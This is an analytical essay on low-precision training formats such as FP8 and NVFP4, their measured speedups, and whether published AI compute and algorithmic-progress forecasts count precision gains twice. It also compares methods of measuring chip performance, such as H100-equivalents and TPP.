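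*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that training a language model was only about 20% faster in NVFP4 than in BF16. The developers used NVFP4 for the first 4.5 trillion of the 6 trillion tokens and BF16 for the rest. If every token otherwise took the same time, the whole run was about 14% faster than one entirely in BF16.

Attention is hard to speed up too. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (Hu, 2026) used 4-bit arithmetic in parts of attention and made a complete training step for an 8-billion-parameter model at most 1.14 times as fast. Once the multiplications are fast, other steps, such as the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities, take most of the time. Every run that used the MXFP4 format for the probabilities and values diverged.

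| Training set-up | Peak relative to BF16 | Measured speed relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| FP8, DeepSeek's method, Hopper | 2× | 1.38× |
| MXFP8, Blackwell | 2× | 1.5–1.6× |
| NVFP4, Dory1.0-4B | 4× or 6× | 1.2× |

Low-precision training doesn't save as much memory as the bit widths suggest either. Dory's developers kept the model's weights in BF16, and kept a master copy of the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's two running averages in FP32. Together these take 18 bytes per parameter, and 4-bit multiplication doesn't reduce any of them.

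The net gain is the measured speedup over BF16 multiplied by q. For 8-bit training on Blackwell, it is about 1.4 or 1.5. For 4-bit training, a speedup of 1.2 with a q of 0.8 gives 0.96, so BF16 would have been better. A speedup of 2.0 with a q of 0.9 would give 1.8. To beat 8-bit training, a 4-bit run with a q of 0.9 must run at least 1.6 times as fast as BF16, well above the speedup that *Dory1.0-4B* reports.

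If the single halving in the four-year example gives a gain of 1.4 instead of 2, effective compute grows 324-fold instead of 463-fold. A forecaster who omits the gain is then less than three months behind instead of five.

### When developers adopt a new format

A hardware series that follows the formats in use has to switch when developers do, and it is hard to establish when that happens. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) looked for the training format of 837 notable models and identified it for 272. FP16 and BF16 each reached about half of new models in around three years and became the default within five. FP8 was just emerging when Epoch AI published the analysis in May 2025, and it would become standard by about 2028 if it followed the same pattern.

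Yet in the 2026 documentation for its *AI Chip Sales* database, Epoch AI writes that it understands major AI labs already use 8-bit formats widely for training. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2025 analysis, which counts models, most of which are small. Suppose 100 models are trained, and the five largest account for 90% of all training operations. If only those five use FP8, then FP8 is used for 5% of models but 90% of operations.

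The count is also biased, because the models most likely to use FP8 are the most likely to be missing from it. Epoch AI couldn't determine the format of many recent high-profile models, whose developers publish few technical details, and it found that early adopters of new formats tend to be around or above the 90th percentile in training compute. For forecasts of frontier training, the chip documentation is probably the better guide, even though it rests on Epoch AI's impression of undisclosed practice rather than a count.

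The public record on 4-bit training is short. As of 7 December 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) knew of no frontier company that trained large models in FP4. NVIDIA published Nemotron 3 Ultra six months later, and Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* had appeared by November 2026. Both show that large 4-bit runs are possible, but they don't show how common such runs are at the companies that disclose least.

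Blackwell's advantage over Hopper depends on when developers can train in FP4, which Hopper chips don't support. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) compared the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100, with the B300, the top Blackwell chip. For training in FP8, the H200 offered about 70% of the B300's price-performance. The figure fell to about 20% if developers could use FP4, because the B300's FP4 peak is three times its FP8 peak.

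The 20% figure assumes that developers get the full threefold gain. At the speedup that *Dory1.0-4B* reports, 4-bit training would be slower than 8-bit, so developers would stay in FP8 and the H200 would still offer 70% of the B300's price-performance. If better software made NVFP4 training twice as fast as BF16, it would be only about 1.3 times as fast as MXFP8, and the H200 would offer a little over half.

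### How many halvings are left?

Only two halvings remain between 4 bits and 1 bit, and Blackwell's tensor cores support no format below 4 bits. Some intermediate steps bring no speedup, because 6-bit formats run at the same rate as 8-bit formats.

Research below 4 bits is mostly about making inference more efficient. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), for instance, reduces the precision of the weights alone. This saves memory when the finished model runs, but as Kumar and colleagues explain, it doesn't make training more efficient, because GPUs need both inputs to a multiplication in the same format. QuEST reduced both weights and activations to 1 bit, and training remained stable, but the model lost so much accuracy that 4 bits was still the better choice.

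Each halving also saves less than the one before. Each NVFP4 number takes 4.5 bits, including half a bit for its share of its block's scale factor. With the same scale factors, a 2-bit number would take 2.5 bits and a 1-bit number 1.5, so two halvings would cut memory traffic by a factor of 3 instead of 4. Very short numbers may also need smaller blocks, which would make the scale factors a larger part of the total.

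Chip designers can keep raising 4-bit speed by giving more of the chip to 4-bit circuits. NVIDIA did this with the GB300 and, according to its preliminary figures, goes further with Rubin, the next generation. Delta-Matching lists Rubin at up to 4,000 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 35,000 trillion in NVFP4 for training, a ratio of almost 9. Rubin's BF16 speed is 1.8 times the B200's, and its NVFP4 speed is about 3.9 times the B200's.

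This can't continue indefinitely either. If 4-bit circuits take up half of the area available for matrix multiplication, giving them all of it can only double their speed. The parts of training that need higher precision set a tighter limit. Suppose 15% of the operations have to stay in BF16, roughly the share of layers that NVIDIA's recipe protects, and nothing else slows the run down:

| 4-bit speed relative to BF16 | Whole run relative to BF16 |
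|---|---|
| 4× (GB200) | 2.8× |
| 6× (GB300) | 3.4× |
| 8.75× (Rubin, preliminary) | 4.0× |
| unlimited | 6.7× |

*Dory1.0-4B* reports 1.2, far below every row of this table, so better software could still speed up training a good deal on chips developers already own. Running the protected layers in 8 bits, which NVIDIA suggests as an alternative to BF16, would double the limit to about 13. But if designers make room for more 4-bit circuits by cutting higher-precision ones, the protected layers run more slowly, and beyond some point the whole training run slows down too.

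## Do published forecasts and estimates count precision gains twice?

A forecast counts a precision gain twice when someone multiplies a hardware figure and an algorithmic figure that both include it. Five published estimates are worth checking for this:

- Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate that algorithms improve about 4-fold a year.
- The figure of about 3-fold a year for running finished models, from *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach and colleagues.
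- A breakdown of the falling cost of matching GPT-2 by Steven Byrnes, who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.
- The Direct Approach model, a 2023 forecast of transformative AI from Epoch AI.
- The projection of computing power that Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, made for AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI.

| Estimate | Format of the hardware factor | What the algorithmic factor counts | Are the two multiplied? |
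|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | No separate factor | Dollars | No |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Fixed, 16-bit or 32-bit | Dollars, after dividing by hardware | No |
| Byrnes on GPT-2 | Fixed, from the same trend | Cost, split by guesswork | Yes, to match a known total |
| Epoch AI, Direct Approach | FP32, plus a term that includes fewer bits | Operations | Yes |
| Dean, AI 2027 | FP16 | No such factor | No |

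None of the five published forecasts and estimates clearly counts precision gains twice. However, someone using Amodei's estimate could easily do so, and Dean's hardware figures leave these gains out.

### What Amodei's 4-fold a year includes

Amodei describes AI progress as a curve relating the cost of training to performance. In the passage Byrnes quotes, an innovation with a compute multiplier of 2 shifts the curve so that a score on a coding task costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds such multipliers, many around 1.2, some around 2, and a few around 10. The innovation could be a change to the model's architecture or "simply a way of running the model more efficiently on the underlying hardware". He adds that new generations of hardware also shift the curve.

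Training in 8 bits fits this definition well, since it reduces the cost by running the model more efficiently. It is less clear whether Amodei had it in mind when he gave the figure of 4. He starts from a rate of 1.68-fold a year that his team published in 2020. This is presumably Hernandez and Brown's result, since their halving time of 16 months gives the same rate. He says that progress has probably sped up since, that the old figure "doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account", and that the number today is maybe 4.

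Hernandez and Brown had themselves listed lower-precision arithmetic among the gains their method missed, so "efficiency" could well refer to it. The sentence can also be read as adding better chips to the total. Each reading calls for a different partner in a forecast:

| What the 4-fold gain includes | What a forecaster should multiply it by |
|---|---|
| Fewer operations for the same result | Spending and a hardware series in the formats developers use |
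| Fewer operations, and cheaper operations on the same chips | Spending and a fixed-format hardware series |
| All of that, and better chips | Spending alone |

Counting precision gains twice can cause a large error. In the four-year example used earlier, BF16 operations per dollar grew 2.9-fold, and one halving of the bits added a factor of two. If the 4-fold rate already included both gains, a forecaster who multiplied it by a hardware series that follows the formats in use would get a result 5.7 times too high. In the passage, Amodei gives only a single rate for the shift in the curve and doesn't multiply it by a hardware series.

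### Byrnes's charge of double counting

Byrnes thinks Amodei's figure of 4-fold a year is "largely confused double-counting", mainly because it seems too big. Amodei has worked on language models for at least seven years, and over seven years that rate compounds to about 16,000-fold. Even if progress used to be slower, Byrnes argues, Amodei must believe in a total of at least 3,000-fold, and just three 10-fold multipliers would make 1,000-fold. Byrnes puts the gain from better learning algorithms since 2018 at less than 10-fold, not counting the Transformer itself.

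To explain the gap between 10 and 3,000, Byrnes considers better training data, methods that let models handle long texts, and "optimizations", his name for savings that don't reduce the operation count. The optimizations are limited, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number can't have less than one bit. He concludes that if they still make up much of the 3,000, Amodei must be including gains that outsiders record as growth in compute.

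In the two earlier examples, the 1.3-fold saving from shorter numbers on a new chip and the recovery of utilisation from 40% to 60%, Byrnes imagines what Anthropic's engineers might do and how Amodei might record it. Amodei is not known to have counted either gain. Byrnes infers what Amodei counts from the size of Amodei's figure.

Byrnes writes that he remains confused, that he has no experience training language models, and that Amodei knows more about it than almost anyone. He also says the long-text methods might account for a factor of 100 or more, though he doubts it.

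The replies to the post weaken the argument from size. One commenter pointed out that Amodei gave a rate for today, not for the whole seven years. Byrnes reworded the passage slightly but said he would be surprised if progress were much faster now than in 2020, when more easy gains remained. Others found a speed-up plausible, one citing the growing number of researchers. The total depends heavily on whether progress sped up. If the annual gain rose steadily from 1.68-fold to 4-fold over the seven years, the total gain would be about 800-fold, a quarter of Byrnes's minimum.

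Another commenter had always assumed that compute multipliers include better data, but Byrnes disagrees, based on Amodei's wording. If the multipliers do include better data, optimizations can account for much less of the total.

A third, who drafted the reply with an AI model, listed the utilisation of several large training runs:

| Run | Year | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (a single V100) | 2019 | 30% |
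| PaLM | 2022 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 39%, "BF16-equivalent" |

Utilisation varied by less than a factor of two in six years, and the commenter concluded that most optimization work only makes up for the extra communication in larger clusters. This fits Byrnes's utilisation example, and he used it in his revision. It's evidence that engineers do a lot of work that outsiders can't see, but not that Amodei counts this work in his 4. (The Llama 4 figure uses the BF16 peak. Against the H100's FP8 peak it would be about 20%.)

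Another reply says it is really hard to separate hardware progress from optimization, because a new chip has new features and using them is itself an optimization. A further reply says advances in quantization (storing and running a model with fewer bits) are tied to hardware, since a 2018 GPU is of little use for running an 8-bit model. Both support Byrnes's view that the gain comes from hardware and software jointly, but neither addresses how Amodei counts it.

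Even if Byrnes is right, precision can explain only a small part of the gains. If developers went from 32 bits to 8 over the seven years, speed doubled with each halving, and the gain from tensor cores is credited to hardware, then precision contributed a factor of 4, or 17% of a 3,000-fold gain on a log scale. For the recent rate, if the move from 16 bits to 8 took three years and brought the net gain of 1.4 to 1.5 estimated above for Blackwell chips, precision added 12% to 14% a year. Removing that from Amodei's annual factor of 4 would leave about 3.5.

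### The falling price of running models

Byrnes notes that three well-known estimates seem to agree. Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of eight months for language models, Amodei's 4-fold a year implies six months, and the 3-fold a year from *The Price of Progress* implies seven and a half. Byrnes argues that the estimates measure different things, and they do treat precision differently. Ho and colleagues' figure excludes the speed-up from using fewer bits, Amodei's may include it, and the figure from *The Price of Progress* includes it.

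Gundlach and colleagues combined two sources. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used to complete a benchmark, and archived web pages from the firm Artificial Analysis gave the lowest price per token on different dates between April 2024 and November 2025. Multiplying the two gives the cost of running the benchmark. The researchers then fitted this equation:

log(benchmark cost) = β₀ + β₁ × log(score/(1 − score)) + β₂ × time

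The second term adjusts for quality, so β₂ measures how fast the cost falls for models with the same score. A β₂ of −1.67 a year means the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

They fitted it mainly to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model beat on both price and score, and report that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To infer technical progress from prices, they restricted the sample to open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of the chips. They then divided by the hardware trend.

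| Benchmark | Models | Annual fall in price | 90% interval | After dividing by hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Frontier | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5 | 3.7× |
| GPQA-Diamond | Frontier, open-weight | 4.6× | 2.2–9.6 | 3.2× |
| GPQA-Diamond | All open-weight | 1.2× | 0.6–2.4 | 0.85× |
| AIME (mathematics) | Frontier | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9 | 8.2× |
| AIME | Frontier, open-weight | 4.7× | 1.9–11.3 | 3.3× |
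| AIME | All open-weight | 2.7× | 1.4–5.2 | 1.9× |

The headline figure of about 3-fold comes from the two rows for frontier open-weight models, and it depends a lot on the restriction to the frontier. Among all open-weight models, the science benchmark shows no algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because many developers aim for something else, such as fast responses, so their models are weak evidence of the lowest possible cost. That's reasonable, but it means the 3-fold figure is a rate for the best models on a particular test.

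The divisor is Epoch AI's trend of 30% a year growth in performance per dollar at a fixed number format, so the result still includes any savings from running models with fewer bits.

For example, if a company switches from serving a model in 16 bits to 8 bits on the same H100s, throughput doubles and competition halves the price. The whole factor of two then counts as algorithmic progress. If the company instead buys newer chips to run the model in 4 bits, the gain also counts as algorithmic progress, except for the part that the chips would have delivered at 16 bits, which the hardware trend accounts for.

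*The Price of Progress* defines algorithmic progress as reducing the operations needed for a task, which would exclude savings from lower precision. But its method measures cost in dollars, which includes those savings. In an earlier post on the project, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues say explicitly that their term "algorithmic innovation" can cover changes that don't save FLOP, such as quantization.

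The prices cover about 19 months, so even one change of format could matter a great deal:

| Change of format during the 19 months | Effect on price per year | What remains of the 3.2-fold rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| 16 bits to 8 | 1.5× | 2.1× |
| 16 bits to 4 | 2.4× | 1.3× |

The last two rows are upper limits because they assume that prices fell in proportion to the number of bits and that the cheapest providers all switched during the period. Some had probably switched before it began. The paper doesn't report which formats providers used, so its data don't show how much of the 3-fold rate comes from lower precision. Byrnes attributes most of that rate to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. A commenter objected that distillation produces a single jump, not a continuing trend. Byrnes replied that as large models improve,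 smaller and smaller models distilled from them can reach the same score.

In the earlier post, Gundlach and colleagues used current prices, mostly from May 2025, for both old and new models, so that every model ran on current chips. They estimated gains of 3-fold to 10-fold a year. Using current prices should also remove much of the gain from lower precision, because a provider can serve an old open-weight model in 8 bits. Precision would then affect the estimate only where old and new models are served in different formats. The later paper used historical prices, so a general move to fewer bits shows up as progress.

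To support its estimate of 3.2-fold a year, *The Price of Progress* also cites *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) by Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues. It says they found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency with hardware held constant. That gain covers two years, from 2023 to 2025, so it equals 1.76-fold a year, while 3.2-fold a year would make about 10-fold over the same period. The annual rates therefore differ by nearly a factor of two, and one is about energy while the other is about money. Gundlach and colleagues seem to use the annual version of the energy result in their conclusion, where they compare it to a price fall of 1.7-fold a year among the weakest models.

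### The 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2

Andrej Karpathy's project nanochat trains a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. By 2026, training took three hours on eight H100s and cost $73. OpenAI's original GPT-2 training run on Google's TPUs cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost has fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, halving every nine months.

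Byrnes suggests how this might break down:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimizations) × 8 (better data)

The 6 is Epoch AI's 30% a year compounded over seven years. The other factors are guesses, which he describes as a quick sanity check. The 8 accounts for the difference in training data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages linked from Reddit, while nanochat uses carefully filtered educational text that suits the tests better.

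Byrnes doesn't state the number format of either run. GPT-2 was probably trained in 16-bit, since OpenAI used TPUs. If nanochat used BF16, there was no move to fewer bits and so no precision gain to count twice. If it used FP8, the gain has to be in the third factor, since the hardware trend holds the format fixed and Byrnes lists quantization among the optimizations. This is inconsistent with his criticism of Amodei, where he preferred to put such gains under hardware. It doesn't cause double counting here because he chose the factors to multiply to a total that was already known. But anyone who raised the hardware factor from 6 to 12, based on the H100's FP8 peak, would also have to halve the third factor of 2.5.

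The hardware factor of 6 looks about right for a 16-bit comparison. On the same basis, the factor for Karpathy's 2024 run was 5.5. The 2.5 is less certain. One commenter said, with low confidence, that Google's TPUs reach about 95% of their peak on a pure matrix multiplication and modern GPUs about 60%. If so, OpenAI's original run started with a utilisation advantage, which leaves less room for later optimizations. Byrnes notes that newer GPUs suit Transformers better in ways that peak FLOP per dollar may not capture.

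### The Direct Approach model

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model estimates when developers will be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. For each year, it compares the effective compute developers could afford with an estimate of the amount needed.

Unlike most forecasts, this one gives lower precision a place of its own. The hardware part begins with the speed of top GPUs, from Epoch AI's 2022 study, which used FP32 for its main analysis. It then adds a factor for "hardware specialization", covering changes to parallelism and memory as well as quantization:

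speed in year t = GPU trend × 10^(h × (t − 2022))

The growth rate h comes from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. Its median is 0.1, or 1.26-fold growth a year, with an 80% range of roughly 1.10-fold to 1.78-fold. For comparison, the different ways of splitting Dally's thousandfold gain attribute between 1.15-fold and 1.40-fold a year to precision alone.

Epoch AI caps the specialization factor at 250. It based the cap on the record of Google's TPUs, the first of which was 15 to 30 times as fast as GPUs of its time, and on a guess that tensor cores and lower precision could together add one or two orders of magnitude. At the median rate, specialization would reach the cap in about 24 years.

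The model's estimate of algorithmic progress starts from Erdil and Besiroglu's work on image classifiers, adjusted for how much faster or slower progress might be in other kinds of AI. Most of their compute figures are operation counts, so the model counts precision gains once, in a hardware term that can rise as developers use fewer bits. A small share of the gains could still be counted twice through the compute figures that Erdil and Besiroglu didn't derive from model designs.

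However, the published equations mistakenly take the larger of the growing factor and 250, when a cap requires the smaller. Read literally, they would include the full 250-fold gain from the first year. Epoch AI's starting value shows that it can't have intended this. The model begins with 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2023, for a $5,000 GPU. If the GPU lasts three years, as in Epoch AI's example, that means about 21 trillion FLOP/s, close to the A100's 19 trillion in FP32. If that figure already included a 250-fold gain, the GPU's speed without the gain would be less than 0.1 trillion FLOP/s. But someone who rebuilt the model from the equations alone could start 250 times too high.

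The bigger weakness is that a single factor covers several things, so a forecaster can't lower the precision part if 4-bit training disappoints, or stop it after two more halvings of bit width, without also changing the allowance for memory and parallelism.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. About 1.65-fold a year comes from making more chips and 1.35-fold from making them better. Dean extrapolates the 1.35 from Epoch AI's historical trend, apparently the 16-bit one, and checks it against FP16 speeds. He expects NVIDIA's Rubin chip to be six times as fast as the H100 with 2.4 times as much silicon. Speed per unit of silicon would therefore rise 2.5-fold over three years, or 1.36-fold a year.

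He states FLOP in FP16 unless he says otherwise. He puts the largest training run in early 2027 at 2 × 10^28 FLOP and adds that this is 4 × 10^28 in FP8. He uses only the FP16 figure to compare the run with earlier models. To estimate the size of the new model, he divides 2 × 10^28 by GPT-4's 2 × 10^25, gets a factor of 1,000, and scales the number of parameters by roughly the square root of that factor. If the developer trained in FP8 and got the full doubling, the factor would be 2,000 and the model could have about 1.4 times as many parameters as he estimates.

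The forecast applies no algorithmic multiplier to these figures, so it can't count precision gains twice on its own. The figures are for a fixed number format, so another forecast that uses them as its hardware factor leaves out precision gains unless its algorithmic estimate includes them.

Dean defines an H100-equivalent by Total Processing Performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in bit-operations. A chip's TPP depends on the number format if its low-precision circuits are unusually fast, as Rubin's are, although Epoch AI calls the measure "precision-normalized". By NVIDIA's preliminary figures, one Rubin chip equals about 4 H100s at its BF16 speed and about 9 at its NVFP4 speed. Dean's projection of 6 falls between the two.

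Some forecasters state the compute of each future training run in both BF16 FLOP and FP8 FLOP. This is more informative than a single number with a fixed conversion, because the ratio between the two changes from one generation of chips to the next. Suppose a data centre full of Blackwell chips can train a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP in BF16 or 10^28 in FP8, and a later one full of Rubin chips can train a model with 5 × 10^28 FLOP in BF16 or 1.5 × 10^29 in FP8. Compute grows by a factor of 10 in BF16, 15 in FP8, and 30 for a developer who switches from BF16 to FP8 between the two. All three growth rates are correct, and stating both figures for each run lets readers choose the rate that fits the algorithmic estimate.

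The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts since producing AI 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a new model that does use effective compute, which combines hardware with software efficiency. The paper doesn't state a number format, or whether software efficiency means fewer operations or lower cost, so readers can't tell how the model treats precision. The new model predicts that AI will be able to outperform a company's best programmers in late 2031, up to five years later than the old model did. About one year of the delay comes from slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and workforce.

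Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 scenario about Europe, reports that the AI Futures Project expects, in forthcoming work, slower growth in global compute than the 2025 forecast projected. Europe 2031 assumes that annual growth will drop from about 2.2-fold today to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print chips. It measures compute in gigawatts, so the choice of number format matters only when someone converts power into operations.

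These revisions affect the AI 2027 dates more than the treatment of 8-bit training does. Dean projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year. If algorithms also improve 3-fold a year, effective compute grows about 10-fold a year, and leaving out a full doubling from FP8 delays the forecast dates by less than four months.

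## How have analysts tried to separate precision from other progress?

Dean's forecast for AI 2027 states its figures in FP16 and sometimes adds an FP8 conversion. That works for a single projection, but analysts who compare dozens of chips over several years need a rule for chips that support different formats. Some convert every chip's performance to one format, and others let the format change over time or weight each operation by its number of bits. A newer approach is to estimate how fast the chips run a real workload. These methods give different growth rates, and each rate must be paired with a different estimate of algorithmic progress.

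### Converting every chip to 8-bit H100s

In its database of AI chip sales, Epoch AI reports computing power in H100-equivalents. It takes the number of dense 8-bit operations (FP8 or INT8) a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's 1,979 trillion, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

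Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because a count of familiar chips is easier to grasp than a total number of operations. It chose 8 bits because it believes developers now use 8-bit formats widely for both inference and training. It also thinks the choice of format rarely matters, since peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. For example, the A100 has 0.315 times the H100's speed at both 8 bits (624/1,979) and 16 bits (312/990).

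Measuring chips' performance in a single number format makes it easy to separate growth in the number of chips from growth in their computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of research summaries, reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the quarter before. Measured in H100-equivalents, shipments doubled to 2 million, so the average chip became about 1.2 times as powerful. A change in the formats developers train in can't have contributed to that increase in power per chip.

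The conversion works less well for chips without fast 8-bit circuits. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) use each chip's maximum speed in formats of 8 bits or more, so these chips get their 16-bit speed. Google's old TPU v3 is in the database at its 16-bit speed of 123 trillion operations per second and counts as 0.062 of an H100, which is rated at its 8-bit speed. If both chips were rated at 16 bits, the ratio would be 0.124.

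The right ratio depends on whether people train on the H100 in 8 bits or 16. A ratio of 0.062 is fair for 8-bit training, because the TPU v3 can't speed up in the same way, but it undervalues the TPU by half for 16-bit training. A growth series from such chips to H100s would also include a doubling from the format change, even though the unit stayed the same. The effect on this database is small, because You and colleagues have since removed the TPU v3 from their sales estimates.

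A missing specification can matter more. Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for its Ascend 910C, so You and colleagues assume it is about twice the 16-bit speed. They estimate that Huawei produced 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000, and the 910C accounts for 460,000 of these. If the chip runs 8-bit arithmetic no faster than 16-bit, the total would drop to about 300,000, well below the interval.

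The 8-bit measure also undervalues chips that NVIDIA built mainly for 4-bit arithmetic. The GB200 and GB300 have the same 8-bit speed, about 2.5 times the H100's, but the GB300 is 50% faster than the GB200 in 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates how much computing power the leading developers use, counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100s and puts the GB300 in the same category.

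The GB300 also costs more than the GB200. You et al. estimate prices of $38,000 to $49,000 for a GB300 and $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200. At the midpoints, a dollar spent on the GB300 buys about 14% fewer 8-bit operations but 29% more 4-bit ones. Measured in H100-equivalents, the GB300 looks like worse value. (Part of the extra cost pays for memory, which H100-equivalents also leave out.) That comparison is roughly right for training at the moment, since *Dory1.0-4B* found 4-bit training only 1.2 times as fast as BF16, and 8-bit training already gives a larger speedup. The measure will become misleading if software for 4-bit training improves.

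To combine H100-equivalents with algorithmic progress, a forecaster has to convert the training runs to 8-bit operations too. An H100 can do two 8-bit operations in the time it takes to do one 16-bit operation, so a BF16 run of 10^24 operations counts as 2 × 10^24. If the developer later trains an equally good model with 10^24 operations in FP8, the count halves and the saving appears once, as algorithmic progress. In nominal FLOP, both runs would count as 10^24 and the saving would not appear.

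### Letting the format change over time

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, when developers were moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training. They had to choose between rating every system by its 16-bit speed and rating it by the highest speed it offered in 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic.

Pilz and colleagues chose 16 bits for their main results. If they had used the highest available speed, systems from the early 2020s that supported 8-bit arithmetic would have looked more powerful than they were in practice, because few developers were training in 8 bits. Extending that trend would also require assuming that formats will keep getting shorter, which they didn't want to claim. They acknowledge that the 16-bit figures leave out real gains that AI companies made.

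The performance of the leading systems grew 2.54-fold a year at 16 bits and 2.55-fold when the format could vary. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the two trends are mostly consistent. But their appendix also breaks the growth into parts, and these differ more:

| Annual growth, leading systems | 16-bit | 8-bit (from July 2021) | Highest available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total performance | 2.54× | 2.60× | 2.55× |
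| Number of chips | 1.60× | 1.69× | 1.46× |
| Performance per chip | 1.60× | 1.54× | 1.77× |
| Performance per dollar | 1.36× | 1.37× | 1.51× |

A supercomputer has the same number of chips whichever format it uses, so the chip numbers differ between columns only because the columns cover different machines or periods. The top ten evidently includes different systems when they are ranked by their highest available speed. The number of chips in those systems grew more slowly, which happened to cancel out the faster growth in speed per chip.

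For effective compute, the relevant row is performance per dollar, because spending is a separate factor. Performance per dollar grows 1.36-fold a year at 16 bits and 1.51-fold when the format can vary, and the 90% intervals (1.29 to 1.42 and 1.43 to 1.60) don't overlap. Over four years, these rates compound to gains of 3.4-fold and 5.2-fold. The 8-bit series grows at almost the same rate as the 16-bit one, which suggests that the extra growth comes from switching formats rather than from faster improvement in 8-bit circuits.

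Company-owned systems give a cleaner comparison because their chip counts grew at nearly the same rate under both rankings (1.82-fold and 1.83-fold a year). Their total performance grew 2.69-fold a year at 16 bits and 3.00-fold a year in the highest-performing format available. Over the six years of data, that difference compounds to a factor of about two, which is the gain that halving the number of bits once should add.

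An analyst could instead switch formats within a series when developers do, but would need to know when that happened. Pilz and colleagues say they're unsure when 8-bit training first became widespread, because developers usually don't report the precision they train in.

The date of the switch to lower precision hardly matters for growth measured over a long period that includes the whole switch, but it matters a lot over a short one. Suppose performance per dollar grows 1.36-fold a year at 16 bits, and developers then double their speed by moving to 8 bits. Measured over two years, growth is 1.92-fold a year if the period includes the switch and 1.36-fold a year if it just misses it.

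An analyst could count a change of format gradually by weighting each format by its share of training operations. If half of all operations ran in 8 bits at twice the speed, the average operation would take three-quarters as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.33 times. But developers rarely disclose which formats the largest training runs use.

A series that follows adoption fits with estimates of algorithmic progress that count nominal FLOP, such as the one by Ho and colleagues.

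### Multiplying operations by their bits

Total Processing Performance (TPP), which Dean uses to define H100-equivalents, is meant to make the choice of number format unimportant. The US government uses TPP to determine which chips fall under its export controls.

Multiplying the H100's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits gives 990 × 16 = 15,840 at 16 bits and 1,980 × 8 = 15,840 at 8 bits. The results also match for some other chips, but not for the GB300:

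| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 15,840 | 15,840 | no 4-bit mode |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |

A GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s in the 8-bit measure that Epoch AI uses for chip sales, but as 3.8 H100s by its highest TPP.

Epoch AI used TPP to work out how much performance buyers got for their money between early 2023 and the end of 2025. The series covers 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, the calculation is:

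performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Weighted by spending on each chip, average performance rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per constant 2025 dollar over the series. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent mostly on H100s, and then roughly doubled each year as they moved to Blackwell chips. The average for chips bought in 2025 was 91% higher than for those bought in 2024. The 49% figure is a weak basis for a long forecast because the three years of data cover little more than one change of chip generation.

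The result also depends on which of the GB300's speeds goes into the formula. Epoch AI almost certainly used the 4-bit speed. It puts the GB300's performance per dollar at 2.33 times that of an H100 costing $26,000, which implies a GB300 price of about $42,000 at the 4-bit speed or about $28,000 at the 8-bit speed. The price range that You and colleagues estimate includes $42,000 but starts far above $28,000.

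Because the GB300 accounted for more than half of spending by the end of 2025, scoring it at its 8-bit speed would lower the average for the last quarter by 18%. The same kind of trend line through the quarterly figures would then show growth of about 40% a year. The other nine percentage points of growth come from the GB300's extra 4-bit speed, which is a hardware improvement but benefits only buyers who use 4-bit arithmetic.

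The mix of suppliers affects the trend too. Google's TPU v6e offers nearly six times the H100's performance per dollar, partly because Epoch AI uses the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas NVIDIA's prices include its large profit margin. If spending shifted from NVIDIA's chips to Google's, measured performance per dollar would rise even if neither company improved its technology.

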